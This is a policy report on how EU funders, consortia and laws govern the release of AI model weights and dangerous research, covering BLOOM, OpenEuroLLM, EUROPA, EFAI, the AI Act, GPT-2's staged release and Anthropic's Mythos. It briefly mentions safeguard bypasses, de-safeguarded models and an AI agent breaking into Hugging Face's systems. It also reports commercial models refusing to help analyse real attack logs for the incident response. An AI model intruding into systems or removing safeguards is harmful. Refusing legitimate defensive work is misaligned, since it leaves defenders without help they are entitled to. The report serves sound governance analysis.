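The funder does not own the results and has no general right to forbid their publication. Partners must notify it before publishing anything they expect to have a major media impact, but they don't need its consent. However, they need its written approval if the material is classified or a security recommendation restricts it. Some calls also let the funder demand open access to results in a public emergency.

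The funder has more control over who acquires a result. If the call for proposals provided for it, the funder can object when a partner wants to transfer ownership, or grant an exclusive licence, to an organisation in a non-EU country that is not associated with Horizon Europe. The partner must first describe the recipient and the planned use, and assess the effect on EU interests, including competitiveness, ethics and security. The funder then has 60 days to object or set conditions, and the partner cannot complete the deal in the meantime. The funder keeps this power for four years after the project ends.

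The rule covers only exclusive licences, so the funder could block the sale of a model to one American company but not an open release that gave the same company the weights for free. The version for Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, also covers non-exclusive licences.

Horizon Europe has a stricter rule for calls that restrict participation for reasons such as security or strategic autonomy. Partners in these projects need prior approval to license results, exclusively or not, to any organisation in an ineligible country. An open licence covers every country, so the rule seems to require approval before a consortium releases model weights openly.

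In an ordinary project, the funder could still agree to amend the grant agreement to mark the weights as sensitive. But the university can't request this alone, because the coordinator submits such requests for the partners. Under DESCA, the General Assembly decides whether to propose the change, which takes four votes if all five partners attend a meeting and three in a written vote. The company could then veto the proposal if it showed that the change would severely harm its interests, and losing its next product might well qualify. Even without a veto, the request fails if the funder doesn't reply within 45 days.

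### When every team has its own funder

In a joint call such as CHIST-ERA's, each national agency funds its own team, so no team has rights under another team's grant agreement, and no single funder can decide for all the teams whether to publish.

The EU adds money to some joint calls through co-funded partnerships, but this does not give the research teams a common funder. The partnership's members sign the EU grant agreement and fund the teams, which are third parties to it. The EU's conditions for these calls mainly concern how projects are chosen, such as requiring teams from at least two countries and a single international ranking by independent experts. ERA-LEARN's *Model Consortium Agreement for Co-funded European Partnerships* adapts DESCA for the partnership itself.

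An agency that considers a paper too dangerous can put pressure only on the team it funds. Agencies may also set different requirements. France's agency requires open data and Slovakia's does not, so a Slovak team could hold back a dataset that its French partner is contractually required to share.

The teams share only the consortium agreement. They cannot copy DESCA's publication clause into it unchanged, because that clause relies on the Horizon Europe grant agreement for part of the procedure, so they have to write in the periods and grounds for objecting themselves. When the agencies set up the call, they could agree that if one of them raises a concern, all will ask their teams to wait before publishing.

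### A disputed paper, day by day

Suppose the five-country consortium has a Horizon Europe grant and uses DESCA unchanged. The company repeats the university's hacking test with its own prompts and writes a paper that includes the ones that worked. Since the results are the company's own, the university can't block the paper just by refusing approval.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
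| 1 March | The company sends all partners its draft | At least 45 days' notice |
| 31 March | The university objects and asks the company to remove the prompts | Last of the 30 days for objections |
| 15 April | The company could publish if nobody had objected | 45 days after the notice |
| 10 May | After failed talks, the company posts the full paper | A breach if the objection was justified |
| 11 May | The coordinator asks the partners to vote on whether this was a breach | At least 10 days to reply |
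| 21 May | Three of the five partners vote yes | 51% of all partners; the company cannot veto |
| 24 May | The company receives formal notice | 30 days to put things right |
| 23 June | The General Assembly may declare the company a defaulting party | The breach must be substantial |
| 29 June | The longest delay the university could have requested ends | 90 days after the objection |

Under the grant agreement's default periods, 16 March would have been both the last day to object and the first day to publish. If the company had removed the prompts in time, it could have published on 15 April.

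The case against the company depends on whether the university's objection was justified. The company would argue that the university was protecting the public rather than its own interests, and the contract's wording gives that argument some support. The company can dispute the General Assembly's vote. Under one of DESCA's options, the dispute goes to mediation and, if that fails within 60 days, to arbitration. The arbitration options allow a party to ask a court for an injunction. The university would have done better to do this before 10 May, but it would have needed to know that the company was about to post the paper.

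If the company does not remedy the breach, the partners can end its participation and its access to their results, and the coordinator can withhold its payments. The partners can also claim damages. DESCA normally caps these at one or two times a partner's share of the project's costs and excludes indirect losses such as lost contracts, but neither limit protects a partner that acted wilfully. The university would still have to prove that it suffered a loss itself, and harm to people outside the consortium would not count.

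Ignoring a justified objection also breaches the grant agreement. The funder can suspend payments to the company, reduce its grant in proportion to the seriousness and duration of the breach, or end its participation. In each case it must first give the company 30 days to respond. The EU can also exclude the company from future funding. These penalties would hurt a university or a small company that depends on EU grants far more than they would hurt a large company with a product to sell.

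## Publicly funded open models: BLOOM, OpenEuroLLM, EUROPA and EFAI

The contracts are written for partners who disagree about publication once they have a result. Projects that build open models usually settle the question much earlier, because they promise the weights in return for public money or computing time. BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, was one of the first very large models built under such an arrangement, and its developers tried to attach conditions to the weights.

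### BLOOM and its forbidden uses

Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, organised BigScience, the research workshop that made BLOOM. More than 1,000 people from dozens of countries took part, most of them volunteers. French public research bodies contributed about €3 million worth of time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. Training took just under four months. The model had 176 billion parameters (weights) and handled 46 human languages.

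Volunteers in BigScience's working groups wrote an ethical charter and then a licence. BigScience was not a legal entity, so it had no assembly of partners with votes, and the French bodies do not seem to have claimed a say in either document. The volunteers wanted researchers outside a few rich companies to have a large model of their own, but worried that some people would misuse it. They let anyone download, alter and sell BLOOM, provided they did not use it for any of 13 listed purposes. Anyone who passed on the model or an altered version had to impose the same conditions on the next user.

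BLOOM's list of banned uses includes exploiting minors, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, giving medical advice, predicting who will commit a crime, and posting machine-written text without labelling it. It does not mention hacking or weapons. Using BLOOM to write malware for a crime would breach only the general ban on breaking the law, which would do little to deter someone already willing to break it.

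Even the listed bans would have been hard to enforce. BLOOM runs on the user's own machine, so its makers could not see how people used it or restrict misuse remotely, though the licence reserved the right to do so. It was also unclear who would sue on behalf of a group that was not a legal entity. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, so a person who got a copy from someone else and never accepted the licence might not be bound by it. No court appears to have enforced the licence.

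Such terms probably do influence people with something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will read the ban on medical advice, and a hosting site can take down a version that breaches the licence. But the terms offer almost no protection against a deliberate attacker. BLOOM was too weak for this to matter much, but the later projects are much more ambitious.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, which started in February 2025, is a more conventional consortium. Jan Hajič of Charles University coordinates its 20 members, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company that AMD bought, co-leads it. The EU's share of the funding comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which has its own security rules, so Horizon Europe's security scrutiny does not apply.

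The promise of "truly open" models also covers testing code and evaluation metrics, and OpenEuroLLM lists sharing the "tools, recipes and intermediate results" of training among its goals. Publishing all of this would make it harder to hold back a single dangerous model later, because an outsider with the data, code and recipe could rebuild the withheld weights by paying for the computing. The project's whole allocation of about 10 million processor hours would cost perhaps $20 million at $2 an hour, which a state could afford but a lone criminal could not.

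OpenEuroLLM's stated goals and its account of its first year do not name a person or committee that approves releases. That information is probably in the consortium agreement, which partners in such projects rarely publish. The project has an international board of AI experts, but the board gives strategic advice on keeping the project in line with other initiatives and EU policies.

The partners aim to get more evaluation results in Europe's languages, including results on safety and on compliance with the EU's AI Act. A bad result would not stop a release unless there was a prior agreement that it should. Releasing Prelude 9B without a safety filter was reasonable for a model of that size. The decision will be harder for the larger model the project plans to train next, although Hajič has warned that the project still needs more computing time for its final models.

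### EUROPA and the contest that required open weights

In February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC JU launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest with a single winner, and made openness a condition of entry. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), published by the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, lists the main terms. The model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and comply with the AI Act and with open-science principles, "including open weights and architecture". A private company under EU control had to lead the consortium. The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

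The winner, announced on 19 June, was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, with the German research organisation Fraunhofer as a partner. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the consortium's model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be "openly available". A few days later, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, went further by promising a reproducible model that companies and governments can run at no cost, according to Marchandon's Reuters report, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. The report gives no exact release date.

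An earlier contest under the same EU project, the Large AI Grand Challenge, gave winners more choice. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, they had to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters and then either release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A team that discovered something alarming could therefore have met its obligations by publishing a paper without releasing the model, though the organisers may not have had danger in mind when they wrote that option.

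The Commission therefore made the main decision about EUROPA's weights in the entry conditions, before anyone had trained the model. Domyn, as leader, presumably decides with its partners when the model is ready. *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that the EU now makes its most consequential choices about AI through funding and partnerships, which outsiders can scrutinise much less easily than legislation. The contest fits that description, whereas a law requiring developers to publish the weights of large models would have gone through years of public argument about misuse.

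Four announcements, two from the Commission and one each from EuroHPC JU (2026) and Domyn (2026), describe the model's size and the computing prize. None mentions a test for dangerous abilities before release, or anyone who could postpone the release. The only relevant condition they mention is compliance with the AI Act, which the guide for applicants may explain further.

That condition could still matter a great deal. If the finished model turned out to be dangerous and the AI Act required Domyn to reduce the risk first, that legal duty would take priority over the promise of open weights Domyn made in the contest. Domyn could then delay the release, and the Commission could not fairly complain. If the Act did not apply, Domyn would have to ask the Commission to free it from a promise that both have advertised widely.

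EUROPA, like Prelude, may add little to what attackers can already download, since Chinese companies give away very strong models. But the contest called for a system that can "outperform current global state-of-the-art systems". If EUROPA did that, it could give attackers something new, and the promise to publish the weights would still apply.

### EFAI

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a plan for a permanent laboratory, launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes an "open, world-class, non-profit AI research lab". Private partners, including AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years, and total funding for the first phase should exceed €1 billion. The countries plan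 to add 100 million processor hours a year. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

Someone will have to decide what "open science" means for this lab, because the phrase is looser than the contest's demand for open weights. A lab could publish its methods and still withhold a model. The founders want an EDIC (European Digital Infrastructure Consortium), a legal form that lets EU countries run a shared body with its own legal personality. The 2022 EU decision that created the form gives decision-making power to an assembly of members and lets the Commission veto decisions about activities funded by central EU programmes. If the EDIC runs the lab itself, seven governments could settle a dispute over a dangerous model by voting in the assembly. The agencies behind a joint call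 have no comparable body. If the lab is a separate non-profit that only receives computing time through the EDIC, its own board would have more say.

EFAI seems to have grown out of a plan that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex, in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, that the founders then expected to launch in late March. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, saw the lab as the right place for research that should stay in-house. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes this research as "security-sensitive and dual-use work that requires careful institutional oversight", and warns that the lab would attract spies. It also argues that a non-profit would escape the commercial pressure to "release or perish", and advises against governing by consensus.

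CFG's lab for sensitive work may be compatible with the lab announced in December, but staff would need to know which results belong to which category. The members could easily write such a rule into the statutes now, for instance by naming the abilities that the lab must test for and the majority needed to withhold a model. Once a model exists, one government will want it for its industry and another will want it withheld, and they will be bargaining over that model as well as the rule.

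### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are about as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk.

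Prelude 9B, at about 5 × 10^23 operations, is almost 20 times below the threshold. EUROPA could fall on either side. By the same rule of thumb, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is well over. But the contest favoured a design called mixture-of-experts, in which only some of the weights work on any one token. If a tenth of them did, the figure would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold. Both the token count and the one-tenth share are guesses, though typical of recent models. EFAI's computing time is of another order. A modern processor does very roughly 10^18 useful operations an hour, so 100 million hours would allow about 10^26 operations a year. The lab could cross the threshold with a tenth of its annual supply.

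The threshold matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the Act exempts open models from some duties only if they fall below it.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
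| Notify the Commission | Not required | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will |
| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Not required | Required |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Not required | Required |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Not required | Required |

To qualify for the exemption, the provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts narrow, proportionate restrictions that protect public safety. A licence that banned only help with weapons might therefore qualify, but BLOOM's, with its long list of restrictions, probably would not.

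The Act also has two exemptions for research. The first covers models built and used solely for scientific research. EUROPA could not claim it because it exists to supply businesses and public bodies, and OpenEuroLLM would struggle to for the same reason. The second covers research and testing before a model reaches the market. A lab like EFAI could rely on it for internal work, and a dangerous model kept inside the lab would largely fall outside the Act.

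The Commission's voluntary code of practice comes closest to a safety test that can stop the release of a model with systemic risk. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine specific dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Domyn signed the code in 2025. If EUROPA crosses the threshold, Domyn would have to make that judgment before it publishes the weights, but it would be judging its own model at the end of a project whose announced purpose is to publish it.

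Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could use these powers on an open model only before its release. The notification duty gives it a chance to act in time, since a provider often knows months ahead that training will cross the threshold.

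In a consortium it may not be obvious who the provider is. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it will usually be the coordinator, or sometimes the consortium as a whole. The coordinator could therefore have to give the Commission a risk assessment for the whole project without having the contractual power to make another partner delay publication.

In the five-country example, if the model were above the threshold, the Act would give the university a strong argument that posting the weights before the consortium had dealt with the hacking risk would be unlawful, regardless of whose interests were at stake. Below the threshold, the university could not make this argument, however good the model was at hacking, unless the Commission designated the model.

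### Openness by default

The political case for open release has grown stronger during 2026. In June the Commission published an Open Source Strategy that encourages public administrations to use open technology. Within days, the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds. The controls lasted only weeks, but Mitchell Baker, co-founder of the Mozilla project, uses the episode to argue for European open models in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), pointing out that people outside Europe had been able to grant and withdraw access as they chose.

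Supporters and critics of openness often point to the same fact, that a release is permanent. This makes a dangerous release so serious, but it also makes an open model a dependable supply. Baker accepts that openness alone does not bring independence. Someone who adopts a Chinese open model gets the weights but no knowledge of how its developers chose the data, and has little ability to maintain it, so Baker advises adopters to have an exit plan.

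Baker's second argument is that closed systems hide mistakes and leave the public to trust a brand, and that officials should learn to question the claim that secrecy is safer instead of retreating into it. Experience with open-source software supports this, because outsiders find flaws and maintainers repair them. Repairing model weights is less effective, because an attacker can keep the flawed version.

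Another argument for releasing models openly is the benefit to the public that paid for them. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* cites a Commission study that found EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and the economy gained €65 to €95 billion. These figures are for software, and the return may be lower for a model that costs millions to train and is out of date within a year. CFG still thinks the economic case for open models is substantial.

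### CFG's case for adding safeguards

CFG wants Europe to have more open models, with openness "granted in proportion to demonstrated safety". Weaker models would face few restrictions, while developers of stronger ones would need increasingly good evidence that they could contain the risks. State AI safety institutes would lead work on the thresholds. If a model exceeded the thresholds but still had scientific value, approved researchers could download its weights, as they can already apply for sensitive medical data from UK Biobank, or use the model in a closed environment without getting the weights.

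CFG's main political argument is that one serious incident could turn the public against open models in general, as accidents turned it against nuclear power. CFG also notes that thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards removed already circulate on Hugging Face. It adds that when OpenAI delayed an open model for extra safety tests, DeepSeek and Alibaba released comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations.

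A supporter of open release could use that last example to argue that European caution achieves little if Chinese companies publish equally strong models anyway. CFG's own estimate supports this objection. It puts the average lag between the best open and closed models at about three months, much less than the 5 to 22 months that Özcan and colleagues reported for 2024, so withholding a model that matched the best closed ones might protect the public for only about three months. CFG answers that Europe has to prepare for dangerous models it does not control, through better defences for infrastructure and shared reporting of incidents. This is a good reason to spend money on defence, but it doesn't show that withholding a European model would do much good unless that model is ahead of everything else people can download.

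The technical half of the programme is also unproven. CFG would fund work on models whose safeguards are hard to remove, and on training models to forget dangerous knowledge. CFG's *AI preparedness* lists research on hardening models for safer open release among its immediate priorities. CFG admits that these methods are at an early stage and may not stop a determined attacker. No consortium could responsibly rely on them today for a model it already knew to be dangerous.

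Both sides propose funding rules that could make the problem worse. CFG suggests giving applicants who take an open approach preferential access to public computing. Baker would fund only projects that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, and pay more to those that are more open than it requires. That definition requires the system to be usable for any purpose, so a project with BLOOM's licence would not qualify. Under either scheme, applicants would get their computing time by promising openness before they had a model to test, as happened with EUROPA.

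A funder could avoid this by promising to release the weights openly unless an outside test found that the model helped attackers substantially more than existing open models do. Most European models would pass easily and come out on schedule. In the rare case where one failed, the argument for European independence would still mostly hold, because European governments and companies could use the model on EuroHPC's machines, under European control. Outsiders would be unable to inspect or change it, which is a real drawback, and the funder would need to find someone to run the service after the grant ended.

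## Staged release, from GPT-2 to 2026

A funder can ask for a staged release instead of releasing weights on schedule or keeping them on public machines for good. The best-documented example is GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse.

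### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first withheld the full model and began to call its approach a staged release only in May. Some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

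Between release stages, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorts possible attackers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. The paper reports some talk of misuse, mostly soon after the first announcement and from people who understood little about the technology, but no sign that anyone was writing code. It acknowledges that state-level groups, which were the most likely to have the means, were hard to observe this way.

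Four outside partners got the larger models early, after long negotiations over terms. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect the model's text. Cornell University asked people to rate the text's credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI saw the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers found that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

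OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, it had estimated that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to work. Despite the unfavourable Middlebury and detection results, OpenAI released the full model in November because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and a growing number of useful applications.

By then the delay had become much less effective. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show how easy it was. A student in Munich planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer work once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger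 models, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

GPT-2's staged release provides little evidence about whether staging prevents harm, because the record would look the same if few people had wanted to misuse the model. But it did influence other developers: Hugging Face held back its large model, as did the makers of Grover, a model designed to generate fake news for research.

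### When publication helps defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate drew comparisons with computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public soon afterwards. One of the Brown students argued that OpenAI's delay was too long because security researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think this comparison is misleading. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and many users get the fix automatically. There is often no similar fix for AI misuse, as OpenAI's detector illustrates.

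The first question is how much a publication would add to what attackers can do. It adds little if they would discover the same thing themselves or learn it from each other, or if they could not understand or apply it. The people who gain most can use the knowledge but could not produce it. An example is the beginner in the five-country consortium's hacking test, who can follow a model's instructions but couldn't train the model.

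How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many more people would work on a defence, whether a good defence exists and how easily it can be distributed. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so publication helped building owners less than it helps software users when a flaw can be patched. A model that finds software flaws is a better candidate for early release to defenders than one that designs biological viruses, because a patch is usually quicker to make and distribute than a vaccine.

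Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the popular argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and want researchers to ask instead what rule they would like the whole field to follow. This conflicts with judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. The marginal test seems right when anyone can already download an equally capable model. If such a model is only expected, Shevlane and Dafoe's question seems right, since otherwise every developer could justify its release by pointing to the next developer's. A public funder is well placed to use this question because its conditions apply to many projects at once.

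### Who waits longest

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models some of these factors mathematically. Withholding weights delays only people who cannot get a comparable model another way. A state agency might steal the weights or find a foreign substitute, but a small hospital's IT security staff probably cannot.

The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each search independently for a substitute, which is either good enough or not. Each group has a constant rate of success, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. If the developer releases the weights now, the expected gain to a group after *t* years is

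q × e^(−λt),

where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute.

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), release gives adversaries an added benefit of e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 after a year and defenders e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50. Withholding the model would therefore deprive defenders of more. But opportunistic attackers, a third group, have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of 1.

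Withholding a model does the most good when opportunists could do serious harm with it and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. If the adversaries already have an equivalent model and opportunists could do little with the withheld one, withholding mainly burdens honest users. Commey gives an example of that burden, although it involves safeguards on hosted models rather than withheld weights. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with a downloadable model on their own machines.

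A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. This gives them a head start only if they put protections in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders deploy at rate μ and the private period lasts *w* years, the probability is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w)),

with λ now the adversaries' rate.

Suppose the five-country consortium gives its model to national cybersecurity agencies in month 34 and must release it when the project ends in month 36. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 per year, which means deployment takes about five months on average. With two months available, the probability is 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45/6)) ≈ 0.72 × 0.44, or about 32%.

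| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Two months | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 32% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 months | 5.5 months | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 6% | 10% | 11% |

The first row uses Commey's baseline. The last row uses the rates in one of Commey's examples, where even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine. The middle row is a guess based on tests by Britain's AISI that Commey cites. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey warns that this lag is not the same as the time an attacker needs to get a substitute working, so the row shows only what would follow if the two were similar.

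Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Nobody has measured the rates for any real release, so the model is more useful for identifying what a release committee should try to find out than for choosing a policy.

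### Claude Mythos and the wait for access

OpenAI had begun by giving everyone a weak version of GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group a very strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations also received access for defensive work. Anthropic kept the weights private and offered up to $100 million in free usage.

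By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and patching them had become the hard part. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. The company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools, so the roughly 200 participants were at most one in a thousand of those.

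That month Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards, and Mythos 5, a stronger one for approved partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that it was about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the examples it had seen were minor and could be reproduced with other public models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

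Some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those shut out. By 27 June the US government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). ENISA got access only in September, three months after Anthropic promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

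Hosted access let Anthropic withdraw the model within hours, but it also let one government decide whether users everywhere could have access. A consortium that hosts a dangerous model on one partner's machines gives that partner's government the same power over the other partners. Hosting it in two countries would reduce that risk but add a second site from which the model could be stolen.

### Downloadable models in late 2026

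Developers of open models have been releasing weights quickly. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, eleven days after it opened a hosted version. On 29 October the French company Mistral released its Large 4 model for download. *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the company advertises advanced coding and cyber-defence abilities, and that organisations can run the model on their own servers. This protects a European hospital from losing access because of an order from Washington, but it also prevents Mistral from cutting off an attacker.

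The most detailed recent guidance comes from China. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sorts open models near the frontier into three zones. Developers may release green models openly. The framework calls for restricted or staged release of yellow models, and for suspension of red models until developers have evaluated them again.

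Tse and colleagues set the limits lower for open models than for hosted ones, because developers lose control of open models at release. They want developers to test the model with its safeguards on, and also to test what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights through further training. The university's hacking test in month 34 may therefore have understated the danger. A proper test would need computing time that the project may already have used up.

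The framework's example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then gave other users hosted access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI helped write it and is judging its own release, so the example is better evidence that the steps are practical than that they are sufficient.

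### What staging asks of a consortium

Staging fails if anyone leaks the weights between steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. In the five-country consortium every partner may hold a copy, so one careless employee could end the staged release. The partners would have to agree before training that only one institution will hold the finished weights. They would also have to accept that approving recipients one by one may require export licences that open release would not.

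Someone also has to monitor what happens between release steps. OpenAI had its own staff and four research partners to do this, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says serious research on social harms takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In a consortium, much of this work would fall after the grant has ended. A university might keep reading public forums without funding, but providing hosted or managed access would need new money.

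Staged release leaves it unclear who would stop the next stage. OpenAI could change its GPT-2 release schedule at any time, and said in August 2019 that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model might lead it to do so. But it set no threshold in advance, and the company that wanted to publish also made the decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that testers would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers repeat their main risk checks before each major decision to go ahead. A consortium could have one outside board choose the early testers and repeat the risk checks, provided that the board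 continues after the project ends.

The partners should also decide what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under OpenAI's plan, the next step went ahead unless bad news arrived, which is risky once the people looking for bad news have left. A consortium that promised open weights has the same default in its grant. It could reverse this by requiring the board's written approval for each step, but if the board stopped meeting, even a harmless model would stay unreleased indefinitely. Setting a date by which a named public body must decide would avoid both problems.

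Finishing training earlier would gain more time with the least sacrifice. If the five-country consortium completed its model in month 24, it would still have staff and computing time for a year of staged release, and the probability of a useful head start would rise from 32% to 70% on Commey's baseline. The partners would have to give up a year of improvements and publish an older model, which a company with a product to sell would resist.

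Otherwise the funder could set aside money for a national supercomputing centre, or later a permanent laboratory such as EFAI, to host the model after the grant ends. The hosting could be temporary. If the four-to-seven-month lag reported by AISI holds, a comparable model would probably be free to download within a year, and the host could then publish the weights without adding much to what attackers already have.

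## Dangerous findings published in part: protein design and cryptography

In October 2025 *Science* used partial publication, the option that had failed for the flu papers in 2012, for a paper on AI protein design and the companies that make DNA to order. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to publish about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it.

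Microsoft led the protein study, and private companies found the weaknesses in cryptography. None of these groups was a state-funded consortium. A company can decide internally what to publish, without having to persuade partners or keep a grant's promise of openness, so a consortium could copy only parts of what these companies did.

### Repairs before publication

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders against known dangerous genes. This screening can stop a harmful protein designed on a computer before anyone makes it. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI design tools could defeat it. In computer tests reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025) found that thousands of AI-designed variants passed the screening.

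The team first worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies to test and patch the checks, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the study. Microsoft also alerted the US government before publication. The work began in late 2023, and by December 2024 the team had described working repairs in a companion paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. *Science* published the main paper ten months later.

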